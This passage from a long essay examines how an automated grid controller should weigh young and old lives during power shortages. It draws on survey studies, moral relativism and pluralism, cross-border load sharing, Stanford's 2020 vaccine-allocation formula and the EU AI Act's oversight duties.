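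There is evidence against the main assumption of this explanation. In *Modern Attitudes Toward Older Adults in the Aging World* (2015), the psychologists Michael North and Susan Fiske combined the results of 37 papers covering about 21,000 people in 23 countries. On the whole, respondents in Eastern countries had more negative attitudes towards old people than respondents in Western countries. Attitudes were especially negative in East Asia and in societies that were ageing fast. Individualism was associated with more positive attitudes, the opposite of what the respect explanation suggests.

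The two findings can both be true. The papers that North and Fiske combined measured what people think of the old, for example whether they seem warm or capable. Someone may think poorly of old people and still believe that their lives count as much as anyone's. A person may also feel strongly bound to defer to the old and resent it. But a weaker preference for sparing the young in car crashes is not good evidence of greater respect for the old. An engineer who gave a controller in Seoul a lower age weight because "Asians revere their elders" would be relying on a stereotype that the attitude surveys contradict.

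### Choosing patients for ventilators

A later survey asked about a real shortage instead of crashes. In *Polarized Citizen Preferences for the Ethical Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources* (2022), Awad, Bago and colleagues asked people during the COVID-19 pandemic how hospitals should allocate ventilators. A polling company recruited nationally representative samples of 1,000 people each in Brazil, France, Japan and the United States. Another 7,599 people from 20 countries, including those four, volunteered to take the same survey on the Moral Machine website.

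Respondents rated from 0 to 100 whether hospitals should consider five criteria: the chance of recovery, age, quality of life after the illness, past help in fighting the virus, and possible future help. They also rated two methods that ignore such differences between patients: a lottery and first come, first served. The researchers counted a criterion as accepted if the respondent rated it above both methods. A respondent could accept any of 32 combinations of criteria, from none to all five.

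In every country, the two largest groups were people who accepted none of the criteria (between 23 and 35 per cent of each national sample) and people who accepted all five (between 12 and 23 per cent). Together they made up about half of each sample. The same two groups were the largest among the volunteers in all 20 countries, although in three of these the lead over the third-largest group was too small to rule out chance.

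Everyone in the first group rejected using age and everyone in the second accepted it, so in each national sample at least 23 per cent of people opposed using age and at least 12 per cent supported it. Fewer people accepted age than accepted the chance of recovery, which a majority accepted in only two of the four national samples. Awad and colleagues class age among the more polarising criteria and advise experts who want to use it to prepare a careful argument.

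The wording of the age question makes these answers harder to interpret. The criterion was described as the number of years patients were likely to live after the illness, with the explanation that this meant giving priority to younger patients. Respondents who wanted to save life-years but thought youth itself irrelevant could not express that view, nor could those who believed in fair innings but did not care about years left.

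The researchers' definition also exaggerates the opposition to triage. Someone who rated first come, first served at 80 and the chance of recovery at 75 would count as rejecting the second, though they evidently thought both were reasonable. First come, first served was the main reason people were placed in the group that accepted nothing. Its average rating in the national samples was between 50 and 66, compared with 13 to 19 for the lottery.

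People who dislike choosing between patients may be happy to have them treated in order of arrival. But a power grid has hardly any queue, so an operator who wanted to avoid choosing between the care homes and the school would have to use a lottery or rotate the cuts. Respondents liked the lottery less than any other method.

### Vaccines and other medical care

Surveys about vaccines produced a different order of priority. In late 2020, before vaccines were available there, Munzert, Ramirez-Ruiz and colleagues surveyed 4,366 people in Brazil, Germany, Italy, Poland and the United States (*Prioritization preferences for COVID-19 vaccination are consistent across five countries*, 2022). Respondents first ranked eight groups. Health workers came first, with an average rank of 2.3. In every country except Germany, the top three were health workers, people with existing medical conditions and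 the elderly. Children usually came fourth or fifth.

The respondents then chose between pairs of invented candidates who differed at random in age, occupation, health and other features. In most countries, candidates aged 61 or 76 were about 10 percentage points more likely to get the vaccine first than candidates aged 27. German respondents instead favoured candidates aged 42 and 61 over the youngest and the oldest. Occupation and health mattered more than age. Nurses and doctors led unemployed candidates by about 30 points, and candidates with a medical condition led those without one by about 15 points.

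Munzert and colleagues also review earlier studies. Duch and colleagues found that people in 13 countries gave priority to the elderly, among others, and that preferences were largely the same across countries. But in the Netherlands, Reeskens and colleagues found no difference in the priority people gave to young and old candidates.

Someone can consistently favour the young in a crash and the old in a vaccine queue. In the crash, each group will die unless the car spares it, so age doesn't show who is in more danger. In the queue it does, because COVID-19 was far more likely to kill an old person than a young one. The invented case, a power shortage on a cold evening, is more like the queue, because the old are in more danger and nobody knows who will die. A designer who used the crash results would be ignoring the more similar survey situation.

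Some surveys find resistance to using age as a criterion even in ordinary medical care. Diederich, Winkelhage and Wirsik, in *Age as a Criterion for Setting Priorities in Health Care?* (2011), surveyed a representative sample of 2,031 people in Germany. They asked about age in abstract questions, medical scenarios and choices between patients, and found little evidence that the public accepted it as a criterion. This fits the German ethics commission's rule against self-driving cars using age to decide whom to spare, but not the Moral Machine results, in which German visitors favoured the young, as visitors from elsewhere did. The two studies used different samples, situations and answer options.

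### Whether people would rather not choose

The Moral Machine gave visitors only two options. The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray argued in *Life and Death Decisions of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) that this format produced the apparent wish to treat people unequally. They ran several studies in which people could also answer that the car should treat both sides equally. Large majorities chose that answer and wanted the car to ignore age, sex and status.

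The Moral Machine team defended its work in a published reply, and the original paper already contains a partial defence. Awad and colleagues point out there that visitors could follow a simple rule, such as always letting the car continue straight ahead. This would treat the ages equally, because chance decided which group was in the way. If most visitors had done this, the preference for the young would have been close to zero. But a visitor who wanted equal treatment had to think of such a rule and stick to it through 13 dilemmas, whereas Bigman and Gray's respondents only had to pick an answer.

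A British survey offers a useful comparison because it presented concrete cases and let people toss a coin instead of choosing a patient. In May and June 2020, Wilkinson, Zohny and colleagues asked 763 people to imagine being a doctor with one ventilator and two patients (*Which factors should be included in triage?*, 2020). In the questions about age, the two patients had the same chance of survival and the same life expectancy, so age itself was the only reason to favour one of them.

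When the patients were aged 82 and 55, 82 and 66, or 71 and 55, between 71 and 79 per cent of respondents still chose the younger one. When they were 72 and 71, 65 per cent chose to toss a coin. Even more respondents chose the younger patient when the researchers said that the older one was also less likely to survive.

The British survey offered different alternatives from Bigman and Gray's, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. "Treat them equally" is an attractive principle that leaves open who will die. Tossing a coin is one way to apply it, but it makes the result look arbitrary. The low rating for lotteries in the ventilator survey is consistent with this. Bigman and Gray also asked what a machine should do as a general policy, while the British respondents imagined making a single decision themselves. The surveys do not settle whether people hold machines to a stricter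 standard of equality than doctors or endorse equality only until they see two particular patients.

The wording of a survey question could decide whether a grid controller favours the young. If officials asked whether the machine should "treat all age groups equally", a large majority would probably say yes, and the officials could then give every age the same weight. If they asked the same people whether to save a child or an 85-year-old, a large majority would probably choose the child.

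The British answers also raise a problem for the load-shedding formula. Respondents were willing to choose between patients when the difference was large, but many preferred to toss a coin when it was small. About half chose the coin toss when the patients' chances of survival were 51 and 49 per cent, and 55 per cent did so when the patients could expect 15 and 14 more years of life. But the formula will cut off whichever site has the lower weighted harm, even if the difference is smaller than the error in the estimates. A designer who wanted to follow these respondents would have to add a margin within which the controller draws lots or rotates the cuts.

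### Who answered the questions

The Moral Machine's visitors were not selected to be representative of their countries. About 70 per cent of those who gave their details were men, and most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. Presumably very few visitors were care-home residents or others who would lose the most if old lives were valued less.

Awad and colleagues tested how much the unrepresentative sample affected the results in the United States. They weighted the responses so that the mix of age, sex, income and education matched census data, and the strongest preferences hardly changed. The correction assumes that an elderly woman who plays an online game about driverless-car crashes thinks like one who does not, which is doubtful. The researchers also did not repeat it for the other 129 countries. In poorer countries, where fewer people are online, volunteers may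 differ more from the rest of the population.

Awad and colleagues asked volunteers and national samples the same questions in the ventilator survey, which allows a more direct check on self-selection. The two largest groups were the same in both. But the volunteers rated the chance of recovery as a criterion 3 to 11 points higher, so self-selection can change how much support a criterion gets without changing the broad pattern. A shift of that size might turn a minority into a majority when an operator is choosing between two rules.

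People's stated priorities are also an imperfect guide to their choices. After the vaccine choices, Munzert and colleagues asked respondents which characteristic mattered most. About 40 per cent named old age, yet age only modestly predicted whom they had picked. Officials who relied on the stated reasons would have given age more weight than the choices supported.

### What a crash leaves out

Like the trolley problem, the Moral Machine survey treated it as certain who would die. It also assumed that the car always correctly identified which pedestrians were children. Awad and colleagues concede that these assumptions are technologically unrealistic but say they needed them to keep the project manageable. The survey therefore does not show how people would weigh a small risk to many children against a larger risk to fewer old people.

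The car also could not spread the harm, whereas a grid operator can rotate power cuts or send buses to the school. Respondents who would sacrifice an old pedestrian for a young one might still object to leaving a care home without heating for four hours when two would have been enough.

The survey also measured opinions about imaginary victims, before any self-driving car had made such a choice. Awad and colleagues expect that views may change once real people die and the public knows their names. Similarly, people who found a weight reasonable in a questionnaire might judge it very differently after a power cut in which twelve named residents of one care home died.

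### How much countries differ

By a rough estimate from the Moral Machine's country values, choices between younger and older people vary far more within countries than between them. If the share of choices favouring the younger group is between 70 and 80 per cent in every country, differences between countries account for at most slightly more than 1 per cent of the variation in single choices. If the range is 67 to 83 per cent, they account for at most about 3 per cent. Part of the variation within countries comes from differences between the dilemmas rather than disagreement between people, since the same visitor may spare a boy who is crossing legally and sacrifice another who ignored a red light.

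The ventilator survey supports a similar conclusion. A Brazilian who rejected every criterion had more in common with the largest group in Japan than with the many Brazilians who accepted them all. The sizes of the groups varied between countries, and the group that rejected every criterion was smaller where more people had died of COVID-19. Awad and colleagues warn against taking this as proof that hardship makes people more willing to accept triage, because they found no such link across American states or over time.

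Within countries, views seldom differ much by social group. Among the 492,921 Moral Machine visitors who answered questions about themselves, none of age, sex, education, income, politics or religion had a large effect on any of the nine preferences. Older and younger respondents both favoured the young. In the ventilator survey, conservatives were more likely than others to reject all the criteria in the United States, but less likely in France.

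Munzert and colleagues likewise found few differences between subgroups and inferred that opinion on vaccines was coherent within each country. This inference is weaker than it looks, because if half the men and half the women in a country favour the old, the sexes do not differ but the country is still evenly divided.

In *Does it matter whose opinion we seek*, a small Polish study, Kolasa and Lewandowski (2015) found a gap between generations. They interviewed 52 people over 65 and 45 pharmacy students, and asked how many moderately ill patients a hospital would have to treat to make up for leaving ten sicker patients untreated. The median answer among older people was always ten, which treats every patient alike, while the median among students ranged from 20 to 100. The questions concerned severity of illness, not the patients' ages, and pharmacy students at one university are hardly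 typical of young Poles. Still, the result is a reason to include old people in any survey a grid operator commissions.

None of these researchers asked about electricity, heating or schools, and most did not measure how much more people think a young life should count. *Preferences for Life Saving Programs* (Cropper, Aydede and Portney, 1994), an older American survey, did measure this by asking people to choose between public programmes that would save different numbers of people at different ages. The median respondent judged saving one 20-year-old to be as good as saving seven 60-year-olds.

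An age weight of 7 is well above the break-even weight of 3, so a controller that used it would heat the school. But 7 is the median, so half the respondents wanted a higher weight and half a lower one, and people might choose a different weight when comparing a ten-year-old with an 85-year-old. The programmes also offered lives saved for certain, with no way of sharing the risk. A survey designed for the grid would have to give the odds of death in each building and let respondents divide the four hours between the buildings. Under the square rule in the second section, someone with an age weight of 3 would give each building two hours, which was not an option on the Moral Machine.

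## Does disagreement between cultures rule out a single rule?

Surveys in which countries weigh age differently suggest an argument against giving every controller the same rule set:

1. Cultures weigh the old and the young differently.
2. A machine should follow the values of the people it serves.
3. No single rule set matches the values of every culture.
4. Therefore, there should be no single rule set.

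### Different values or different circumstances

A survey may find that people in two countries would save different people even though they share the same values, because they hold different beliefs about the facts. Rachels (1999), in *The Challenge of Cultural Relativism*, imagines a society that refuses to eat cows, even when food is short, because its members believe that a cow might be someone's reborn grandmother. They agree with other societies that it is wrong to eat one's grandmother and disagree only about whether a cow could be her.

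Rachels treats explorers' reports about the Inuit in a similar way. Some families killed newborns and left feeble old people in the snow to die. But a mother nursed each child for four years or longer and could carry only one in her parka, so Rachels attributes the infanticide to hardship, not to a lower regard for children. He explains the treatment of old people in less detail, though hardship is a plausible reason for that too.

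In the invented case, a difference in family care alone could reverse the controller's choice. Suppose two regions both want to save the most lives. In the first, care-home residents have nowhere else to go, and cutting their power causes the usual 1.2 expected deaths. In the second, relatives can take in three-quarters of the residents for the evening, so the figure falls to 0.3, below the school's 0.4. The first region would heat the care homes and the second would heat the school. The regions differ only in how many residents can stay with family, but an observer who saw only the two orders might think that the second region cared less about its old people.

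If two regions accept the fair innings view, but people normally live to 80 in one and 60 in the other, a woman of 65 has priority in the first and not in the second. Pensions change who else suffers when someone dies. Where old people have no pension and live on what their grown children earn, a young worker's death can also ruin his parents, but where a grandmother's pension feeds the household, her death can leave children hungry. People in both places may share the aim of protecting those who depend on the person at risk.

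The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *A Dialogue*, compares moral differences between cultures to two rivers. The Rhine flows north and the Rhone south, but both rise in the same mountain and gravity moves both; only the slope of the ground differs. One of Hume's own examples fits this comparison badly. He thinks the French of his day gave up some marital fidelity for an easier social life, and he grants that both are good and hard to reconcile. So two nations can agree on the facts and on what is valuable but disagree about how much of one good to give up for another, and an age weight in an allocation rule sets a trade-off of this kind.

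Wong (1998), in *Descriptive relativism*, reports a broader reply that circumstances explain some moral disputes but not others, such as whether to sacrifice one innocent person for the sake of a hundred. The Moral Machine cannot show whether circumstances explain the dispute over age, because visitors had to guess how many years each character had left and who depended on that character. To isolate values, researchers would have to give people in several countries the same information about both.

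### Preferences, rightness and consent

The second premise has support among engineers. *Ethically Aligned Design*, guidance published by the international engineering association IEEE, says that machines acting in a human community should follow its social and moral norms, and that designers should start by identifying the norms of the particular community where the machine will work. But the document's first general principle is respect for internationally recognised human rights, so it does not leave everything to local norms.

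Some limit is necessary because people can prefer something that is wrong. Rachels points out that some societies have believed the earth is flat, and nobody concludes that its shape is a matter of opinion. He also imagines a South African in 1975 wondering whether apartheid was right. If a society's code settled such questions, he would only have had to check that the policy conformed to it. If most people in a region wanted the controller to cut power to an ethnic minority's district first, obeying them would still wrong the people who live there.

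Preferences can also rest on mistakes. Residents who put the school first because they think cold is more dangerous to children than to frail old people might change their minds if they saw figures showing the opposite.

A defender of the premise can reply that a shared institution needs consent as well as a correct rule. People cannot easily switch to another grid, and they disagree in good faith about how much weight to give age. If distant experts chose the weight, residents could fairly complain that they had no say, even if the experts chose well. The rule might also fail in practice, because local engineers may override a machine whose orders they find shameful.

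The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) describes a principle of Wong's that comes close to this reply. Roughly, we should not interfere with people unless we could justify doing so to them if they were rational and well informed. Officials could then set aside a preference based on a false belief about cold, but would need a better reason to set aside one that people would still hold once they knew the facts. The principle also protects the minority district, because officials must justify the rule to its residents too.

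Actual agreement is a weaker safeguard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an agreement made while a few people hold great power over the rest of society. Accepting it may be prudent for the weaker side, but that hardly gives the agreement moral authority. Care-home residents who depend on the local council for their beds might accept low priority because they are afraid to object. The premise is more plausible if it requires only a set of rules that the people served could accept on fair terms, within limits that no majority may override. Who counts as the people served is a separate question.

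### Relativism, universalism and pluralism

Two hypothetical regions, one coastal and one inland, each have their own controller and face the same shortage as in the invented case. Most people on the coast would count a child's life four times as much as an old person's, while most people inland would count a child's life half as much as an old person's. With 6 MW, a controller following its region's values would heat the school on the coast and the care homes inland. Philosophers disagree about whether at least one region must be mistaken.

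Moral relativists hold that whether a moral judgement is true or justified depends on the traditions, convictions or practices of a group. The American Anthropological Association took this position in 1947, during the United Nations debate on human rights. A relativist would have each controller use its own region's weight, and could call both choices right. Many people add that outsiders should not judge or interfere. *Moral relativism* (Wong, 1998) treats this as a separate doctrine, and it does not follow from relativism. If all duties depend on local standards, so does the duty to leave others alone, and coastal standards might require people to rescue children everywhere.

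Relativism has trouble accounting for dissent within a culture. Suppose a third of the coast's residents think the old should come first. If the coastal code settles what is right on the coast, they are mistaken simply because they reject it. Rachels observes that a reformer in such a society may accuse it of failing its own ideals but may not challenge the ideals themselves. A relativist can soften this problem by appealing to the code's deepest standards instead of current opinion. The dissenters could then argue that the coast has always put the most helpless first, and that care-home residents are the most helpless. But this reply doesn't help dissenters who reject those standards too.

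People who belong to several cultures pose another problem. A nurse who grew up inland, lives on the coast and follows a religion with its own teaching about elders may find that her groups disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there seems to be no objective way to determine which groups morality is relative to. Making morality relative to each person would avoid choosing among her groups, but it would not help the controller, because one feeder supplies her and all her neighbours, and any rule for that feeder will go against somebody's morality.

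Universalists, whom philosophers often call objectivists, hold that moral judgements are true or false whatever a person's culture. A universalist would normally have both controllers use the same weight. The controllers could still give different orders, because the same weight gives different results where families can take in care-home residents. Finding the right weight is harder. Some universalists derive morality from reason, as Kant did, and others from human nature, as Aristotle did, but neither approach obviously yields a number. Even a universalist who is sure that a region has the wrong weight does not have to support overruling the region.

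The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* defines value pluralism as the view that there are many different moral values. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin held that some of these are universal, but that objective values can conflict and be incommensurable, which Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, defines as lacking a common measure. A pluralist could say that the coast is right to care about how much life a child stands to lose, that the inland region is right to care about what it owes its elders, and that the two concerns have no common measure.

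A pluralist could let each controller use its region's weight, as a relativist would, but for a different reason. Yumatle explains in *Pluralism* that pluralists, unlike relativists, do not make culture the final moral authority. They can reject a rule that a whole region favours, such as one that gives old people no weight. Wong's later theory combines the two views. He argues that more than one morality can be true, but that human needs limit which ones can be, and that true moralities often share values but rank them differently.

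Pluralism alone does not show that regions should choose their own weights. If neither 4 nor ½ is the better weight, a national government could pick one for both regions without choosing a worse one. *Value pluralism does not support liberalism*, a reply to the political theorist William Galston, similarly argues that toleration of different ways of life does not follow from values being incommensurable. Letting each region decide needs another justification, such as the need for consent.

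### Which parts of a rule set can be the same

The third premise is true if matching a culture's values means using the exact weights its people would choose. But rule sets with different weights can lead to many of the same orders. The rules for both regions would put the hospital first and differ only on the last 2 MW.

The premise also holds within each region. People in the same country disagree with each other more than countries do, so no rule set matches everyone on the coast either. If that ruled out a shared rule set, no town could have one, yet the controller needs one to run. The conclusion therefore does not follow as it stands, though a narrower version might, depending on which part of the rule set is supposed to be the same everywhere.

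| What is the same everywhere | Example | What regions can still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibitions | Never rank sites by ethnic group | Any order of priority that the ban allows |
| Procedure | Hold public hearings on the weights and review them every four years | The weights themselves |
| Principle | Minimise weighted harm | What counts as harm, and the weights |
| Numerical weights | Count a child's life twice as much as an old person's | How to measure local risks |

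The argument is strongest against uniform weights. People who agree on facts and values can still disagree about the weights, and a small difference can change who loses power. With a national age weight of 2, the machine would heat the care homes in both regions. Most people on the coast would object, and it may be impossible to show them why 2 is better than 4.

Even so, the case against uniform weights is not conclusive within one country. Citizens may reasonably say that an old man's claim to heating should not depend on which region he lives in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews experiments in which people were more likely to say that only one side of a moral dispute could be right when both sides shared a culture. Different weights may therefore seem more acceptable between countries than within one.

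A common principle is easier to accept because it doesn't fix how much each harm counts, although anyone who agrees with Taurek would object to adding up harms at all. A common procedure requires even less agreement, and the European Union already has one for electricity crises. A 2019 EU regulation requires each member state to specify which categories of users its national law protects from disconnection, and to justify that protection. Each state must consult its neighbours on its draft plan and update the plan at least every four years. Crisis measures must also be transparent, proportionate and non-discriminatory. Member states therefore share a procedure and a ban on discrimination, but each decides which users to protect.

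The argument from disagreement is weakest against uniform prohibitions, because a ban can exclude a few options without ranking the rest. Regions with age weights of 4 and ½ can both obey a ban on ranking sites by ethnic group. Some bans also have support in every society. Rachels argues that a society without a rule against murder would collapse, because nobody could safely cooperate with strangers.

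That argument shows only that a society must protect enough of its members to survive. Slave-owning societies did so for centuries, so the case for a ban on ethnic ranking cannot rest on what every society needs. It rests on the moral claim that a majority's preference cannot justify treating a minority's lives as worth less. Some bans are also hard for cultures to share. The German ethics commission's rule against using age, for example, would forbid the weights that both regions want if officials applied it to the grid. The argument from disagreement counts against a ban that settles the disputed question as much as it counts against a uniform weight.

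### A grid that crosses a border

Separate controllers let the coastal and inland regions follow different weights, but this no longer works if they share a grid. Suppose a national border runs between them and a power line crosses it. The coastal city has its usual 6 MW of supply for 8 MW of demand. The inland region has just enough power for itself, and its school is closed for the evening. To send 2 MW to the coast, it would have to cut off either its hospital or its care homes. Relatives can take in half the care home residents, so cutting off the homes would cause 0.6 expected deaths.

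| Site cut for the evening | Expected deaths | Harm by the coastal weight (4) | Harm by the inland weight (½) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coastal care homes | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Coastal school | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Inland care homes | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The best plan is to cut the inland care homes under the coastal weight and the coastal school under the inland weight. Each region's values put the cut across the border, even though neither region counts its own people's lives for more.

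Telling the machine to follow the values of the people it serves does not help, because it serves both regions and their values differ. A relativist has no single society whose standards could settle the matter. A universalist may be sure there is a right answer, but each region thinks its own weighting produces it. A pluralist might accept either plan, so cannot choose between them.

The regions could avoid the dispute by closing the border. The coast would then cut its own care homes, which would cause 1.2 expected deaths. By both weights, that is worse than cutting the inland care homes, so regions with opposite priorities still have a reason to agree to send help. But inland families could ask why their grandparents should go cold to keep a coastal school open, when closing the school would cause fewer deaths.

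Countries in southern Africa have faced a version of this problem. During a severe shortage in January 2008, South Africa announced that it would temporarily stop exporting electricity, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Power cuts cripple Southern Africa*. By 2015 it was sharing the cuts instead. Eskom said in Fin24's *Eskom continues to export power* that its partners in the regional power pool had to shed load in proportion when South Africa did. Engineering News' *Eskom imposes same 10% reduction stipulation on neighbouring countries* reported that this meant a 10 per cent reduction for Swaziland and Lesotho. Swaziland would have lost 25 MW of its full allocation of 250 MW, and Lesotho 9 MW of its 90 MW.

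A proportional rule fixes how much power each country gives up and lets each choose its own sites, so the countries do not have to agree about age. The two invented regions could do something similar by each going without 2 MW for two of the four hours. Under the square rule in the second section, cutting the coastal care homes for two hours causes 0.3 expected deaths and cutting the inland ones causes 0.15, for a total of 0.45. By its own weight, the coast would prefer this plan to every whole-evening plan. The inland region would prefer it to all of them except the one that cuts the coastal school.

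Cutting each country's supply by the same percentage can still cause unequal harm, since a country that uses most of its electricity for hospitals and water pumps has little it can safely cut. Eskom's terms also differed between neighbouring countries. It could cut supplies to Botswana and Namibia when it declared load shedding at home. This difference presumably came from their contracts, not from a view about who should be served first.

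The EU regulation on EUR-Lex requires member states to help one another in a spirit of solidarity where they have the technical ability. They must agree in advance on the maximum amount of electricity, what triggers the help and how to compensate the country that gives it. Compensation can pay for the power but cannot undo the 0.6 expected deaths, so the inland government would still have to decide whether it could agree to give up its care homes' heating. It would have little reason to agree if it nearly always gave help and seldom needed any.

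## Whose values have a claim to govern the machine

Officials writing one set of rules for people who disagree must first decide whose views to include. Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, divides the problem into three decisions: standing (whose values count), measurement (how to find out what those people value), and aggregation (how to combine their values).

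An official in the invented case might give standing to every adult in the city, measure their views with a survey and use the median age weight. Changing any of these decisions could change which building the controller heats. Baum cites a review of 41 studies that measured how people compare present with future gains. The discount rates ranged from −6 per cent, at which later gains count for more, to an infinite rate, at which they count for nothing. The studies covered different goods, such as money and health, but Baum attributes much of the spread to their methods.

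Baum argues that designers cannot avoid moral choices by telling a machine to learn what society wants. They first have to decide whose views count, how to measure those views and how to combine them, because any process for deciding who has a say needs somebody to start it. Women in the United States, for example, got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

Standing in this sense means having a say in the rules, which is different from having one's welfare count under them. The children in the school shelter have no say in the age weight, but the controller's table includes their expected deaths. A set of rules can leave people out by giving them no say or by not counting their welfare.

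In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel argues that finding the right moral theory and building it into a machine would not be enough. He doubts that any current theory is the whole truth, since in some cases each of the main Western theories gives either a strongly counterintuitive answer or no definite one. Even if engineers found the true theory, they probably could not convince everyone of it, because, as Rawls argued, reasonable people go on disagreeing about values whatever the evidence. Building the theory into a powerful machine would therefore force it on people who reject it. Gabriel instead looks for principles that people with different moralities could accept as fair.

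He suggests looking for principles that many traditions already endorse for their own reasons, such as human rights. Officials could also ask what people would choose behind Rawls's "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own beliefs or place in society, or let people deliberate and vote. None of these methods easily settles who gets the last 2 MW. Appealing to human rights leaves the choice open because people at both sites have a right to life. Behind the veil, someone who wanted the best chance of surviving the evening would heat the care homes, while someone who wanted the most years of life would heat the school. A vote would produce an answer, but somebody would first have to decide who could vote.

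Gabriel's argument assumes that people are free and equal, which is itself a moral view that a defender of caste would reject. The assumption is hard to avoid, because without it nobody would owe a justification to the people who disagree.

### Designers and vendors

The people who build a controller set its values unless someone else does. They have some claim to do so, because they understand what each weight does in practice and can test it before anyone depends on it. But knowing how to build the machine gives them no authority over the people it serves. Baum quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else".

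Designers' choices can go wrong, as they did at Stanford's hospitals in December 2020. The hospitals wrote a formula to decide which employees would get the first 5,000 doses of COVID-19 vaccine. According to a letter from the chief residents, described in Palo Alto Online's *Stanford's resident doctors largely cut out of first COVID-19 vaccinations* (2020), the resulting list included only seven residents and fellows, who are doctors in training, and left out more than 1,300. Route Fifty's *Only Seven of Stanford’s First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents* (2020) reported that the hospital had asked residents that same week to volunteer for extra intensive-care shifts.

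The formula awarded points based on age, job and state health guidelines. MIT Technology Review reported that scores rose with age and that staff who were 65 and over or 25 and under got extra points. Most residents are between those ages, so they didn't qualify for the extra points. They also rotate between departments, so they had no assigned "location" to enter and, by their own account, scored zero for it.

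In *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm*, Ross and Brodwin (2020) report that the formula seems to have aimed at preventing deaths rather than infections, which would explain its emphasis on age. It also seems to have used the typical risk of a job instead of each staff member's actual exposure. A 68-year-old clinician who now saw patients only by video could outrank a resident who met dozens of infected patients a day. The designers could defend putting deaths ahead of infections as a value judgment, but the formula also counted a missing location as zero risk, which was a mistake.

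Stanford's leaders at first blamed the algorithm. A director told protesters that "ethicists and infectious disease experts" had worked on it for weeks, according to the Greenlining Institute's *Concerns over biased algorithms grow as computers make more decisions*. But people had written every instruction in the formula, and it did not learn anything from data. The chief medical officer apologised, and Stanford Medicine accepted "complete responsibility" and revised the plan. The chief residents replied that the hospital had known of the error since Tuesday, three days before the first injections, and had changed nothing. Michigan Public (2020) noted that Stanford had not answered NPR's request to explain the process.

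In an interview for Marketplace's *Algorithms for vaccine distribution have a weakness* (2021), the journalist Karen Hao pointed out that no residents had helped make the decision and that staff could not give feedback once the formula was in use. Andrew Beam, a Harvard epidemiologist quoted by Ross and Brodwin, thought a simple test would have been enough: emailing the tool to staff, asking them to enter their details and seeing who came first. Stanford later set up a committee to consider the interests of everyone affected.

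A grid controller could make the same mistake about where people are. If it scored sites by the number of vulnerable people registered there, a church hall that opened as a shelter that afternoon would score zero.

### The operator

A hospital or utility has a stronger claim than a software vendor to set the machine's values because it knows its own sites, answers to regulators and courts for what the machine does, and can change a bad rule within a day. Institutions commonly write their own rules for allocating the resources they hold, as Elster's work on local justice shows.

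But an operator also has interests of its own. Suppose the school in the invented case has a contract with a heavy penalty for interruptions and the care homes do not. A utility that minimised its costs would heat the school without considering anyone's age, and expected deaths would be 1.2 instead of 0.4. Households on the grid cannot easily switch to another utility, so competition would do little to correct this.

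Baum describes a similar problem with self-driving cars. One study found that a car's energy efficiency varied by 13 per cent depending on how engineers programmed it to drive. If a car learns its driving style from its occupants, who may like to travel fast, the people who live with the pollution have no say. A controller that learned from customers' complaints would likewise reflect the preferences of customers with the time and confidence to complain.

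### Doctors and engineers

Professions have codes of conduct, training and disciplinary bodies, and their members can refuse an employer's order on professional grounds. Doctors also have long experience of triage, and many patients would rather trust a doctor's judgement than a minister's.

But their expertise mostly concerns questions of fact. A cardiologist can estimate a patient's chance of surviving but is no better placed than the patient's neighbour to say how much a child's life should count. National medical bodies facing the same virus in March 2020 disagreed about how to weigh age. Decisions about the grid also involve several professions. Hospital doctors have a duty to their own patients, which makes them poor judges between the hospital and a school, and electrical engineers have no tradition of ranking lives. Care workers may know most about how residents cope with cold, but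 they have less influence than doctors or engineers.

IEEE recommends that governments and industry identify the kinds of decision that nobody should ever delegate to machines. Professional bodies could help draw up such a list without setting the weights themselves.

### Elected government and the courts

A government has authority over everyone on the grid, including those who disagree with it, and voters can remove it. Gabriel argues that democratic processes can make principles binding in a way that good arguments alone cannot, because people have endorsed those principles. Ministers and judges already set priorities for electricity, as in Ukraine and South Africa.

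Ministers also want to win elections, which gives them a reason to spare marginal districts. Courts can protect people whose side loses elections, and judges have to give reasons, but judges mostly rule only on what the parties bring to them. The South African applicants, for example, had not asked the court to protect care homes, so the order did not cover those homes.

Legislators can also control the process without choosing the weights. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does this for the systems it lists as high-risk in Annex III. Point 5(d) covers AI that ranks emergency calls, dispatches ambulances and other first responders, or triages emergency patients. Point 2 covers AI used as a safety component in supplying electricity, water, gas or heating. A controller that cuts load to stop the grid collapsing probably qualifies, but it is less clear whether a separate program that only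 picks which sites lose power would.

| Article | What it requires | What it could mean for the grid controller |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | The provider must identify and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Test an evening when the school is a shelter |
| 10 | The provider must check training and test data for gaps and bias | Look for districts that past engineers cut too often |
| 12 | The system must record events automatically | Log each cut |
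| 13 | The provider must explain the system's abilities and limits to the operator | State how uncertain the death estimates are |
| 14 | People must be able to understand, override and stop the system | Let an engineer reverse a cut |
| 26 | The operator must assign competent overseers and monitor the system | Train the night shift |

These duties govern how carefully people build and run the machine, not whether a child's life should count once or four times. The Act as adopted also gives people affected by a grid controller fewer rights than patients ranked by a triage system. Article 27 requires public bodies and private providers of public services to assess the effect on fundamental rights before using most Annex III systems, and Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them. Both articles exempt the infrastructure systems in point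 2 of that annex.

The Act's definition of AI leaves another gap. Recital 12, part of the explanatory text, says the definition should not cover systems that only execute rules written by people. A controller that follows a fixed priority list would therefore probably fall outside the Act, even if one that learned the same priorities from engineers' logs fell inside it. Stanford's formula would probably have fallen outside the Act too.

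The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had taken effect on 27 July. The law postponed the duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, so operators of emergency AI in Europe have at least until then to meet them.

### The affected public

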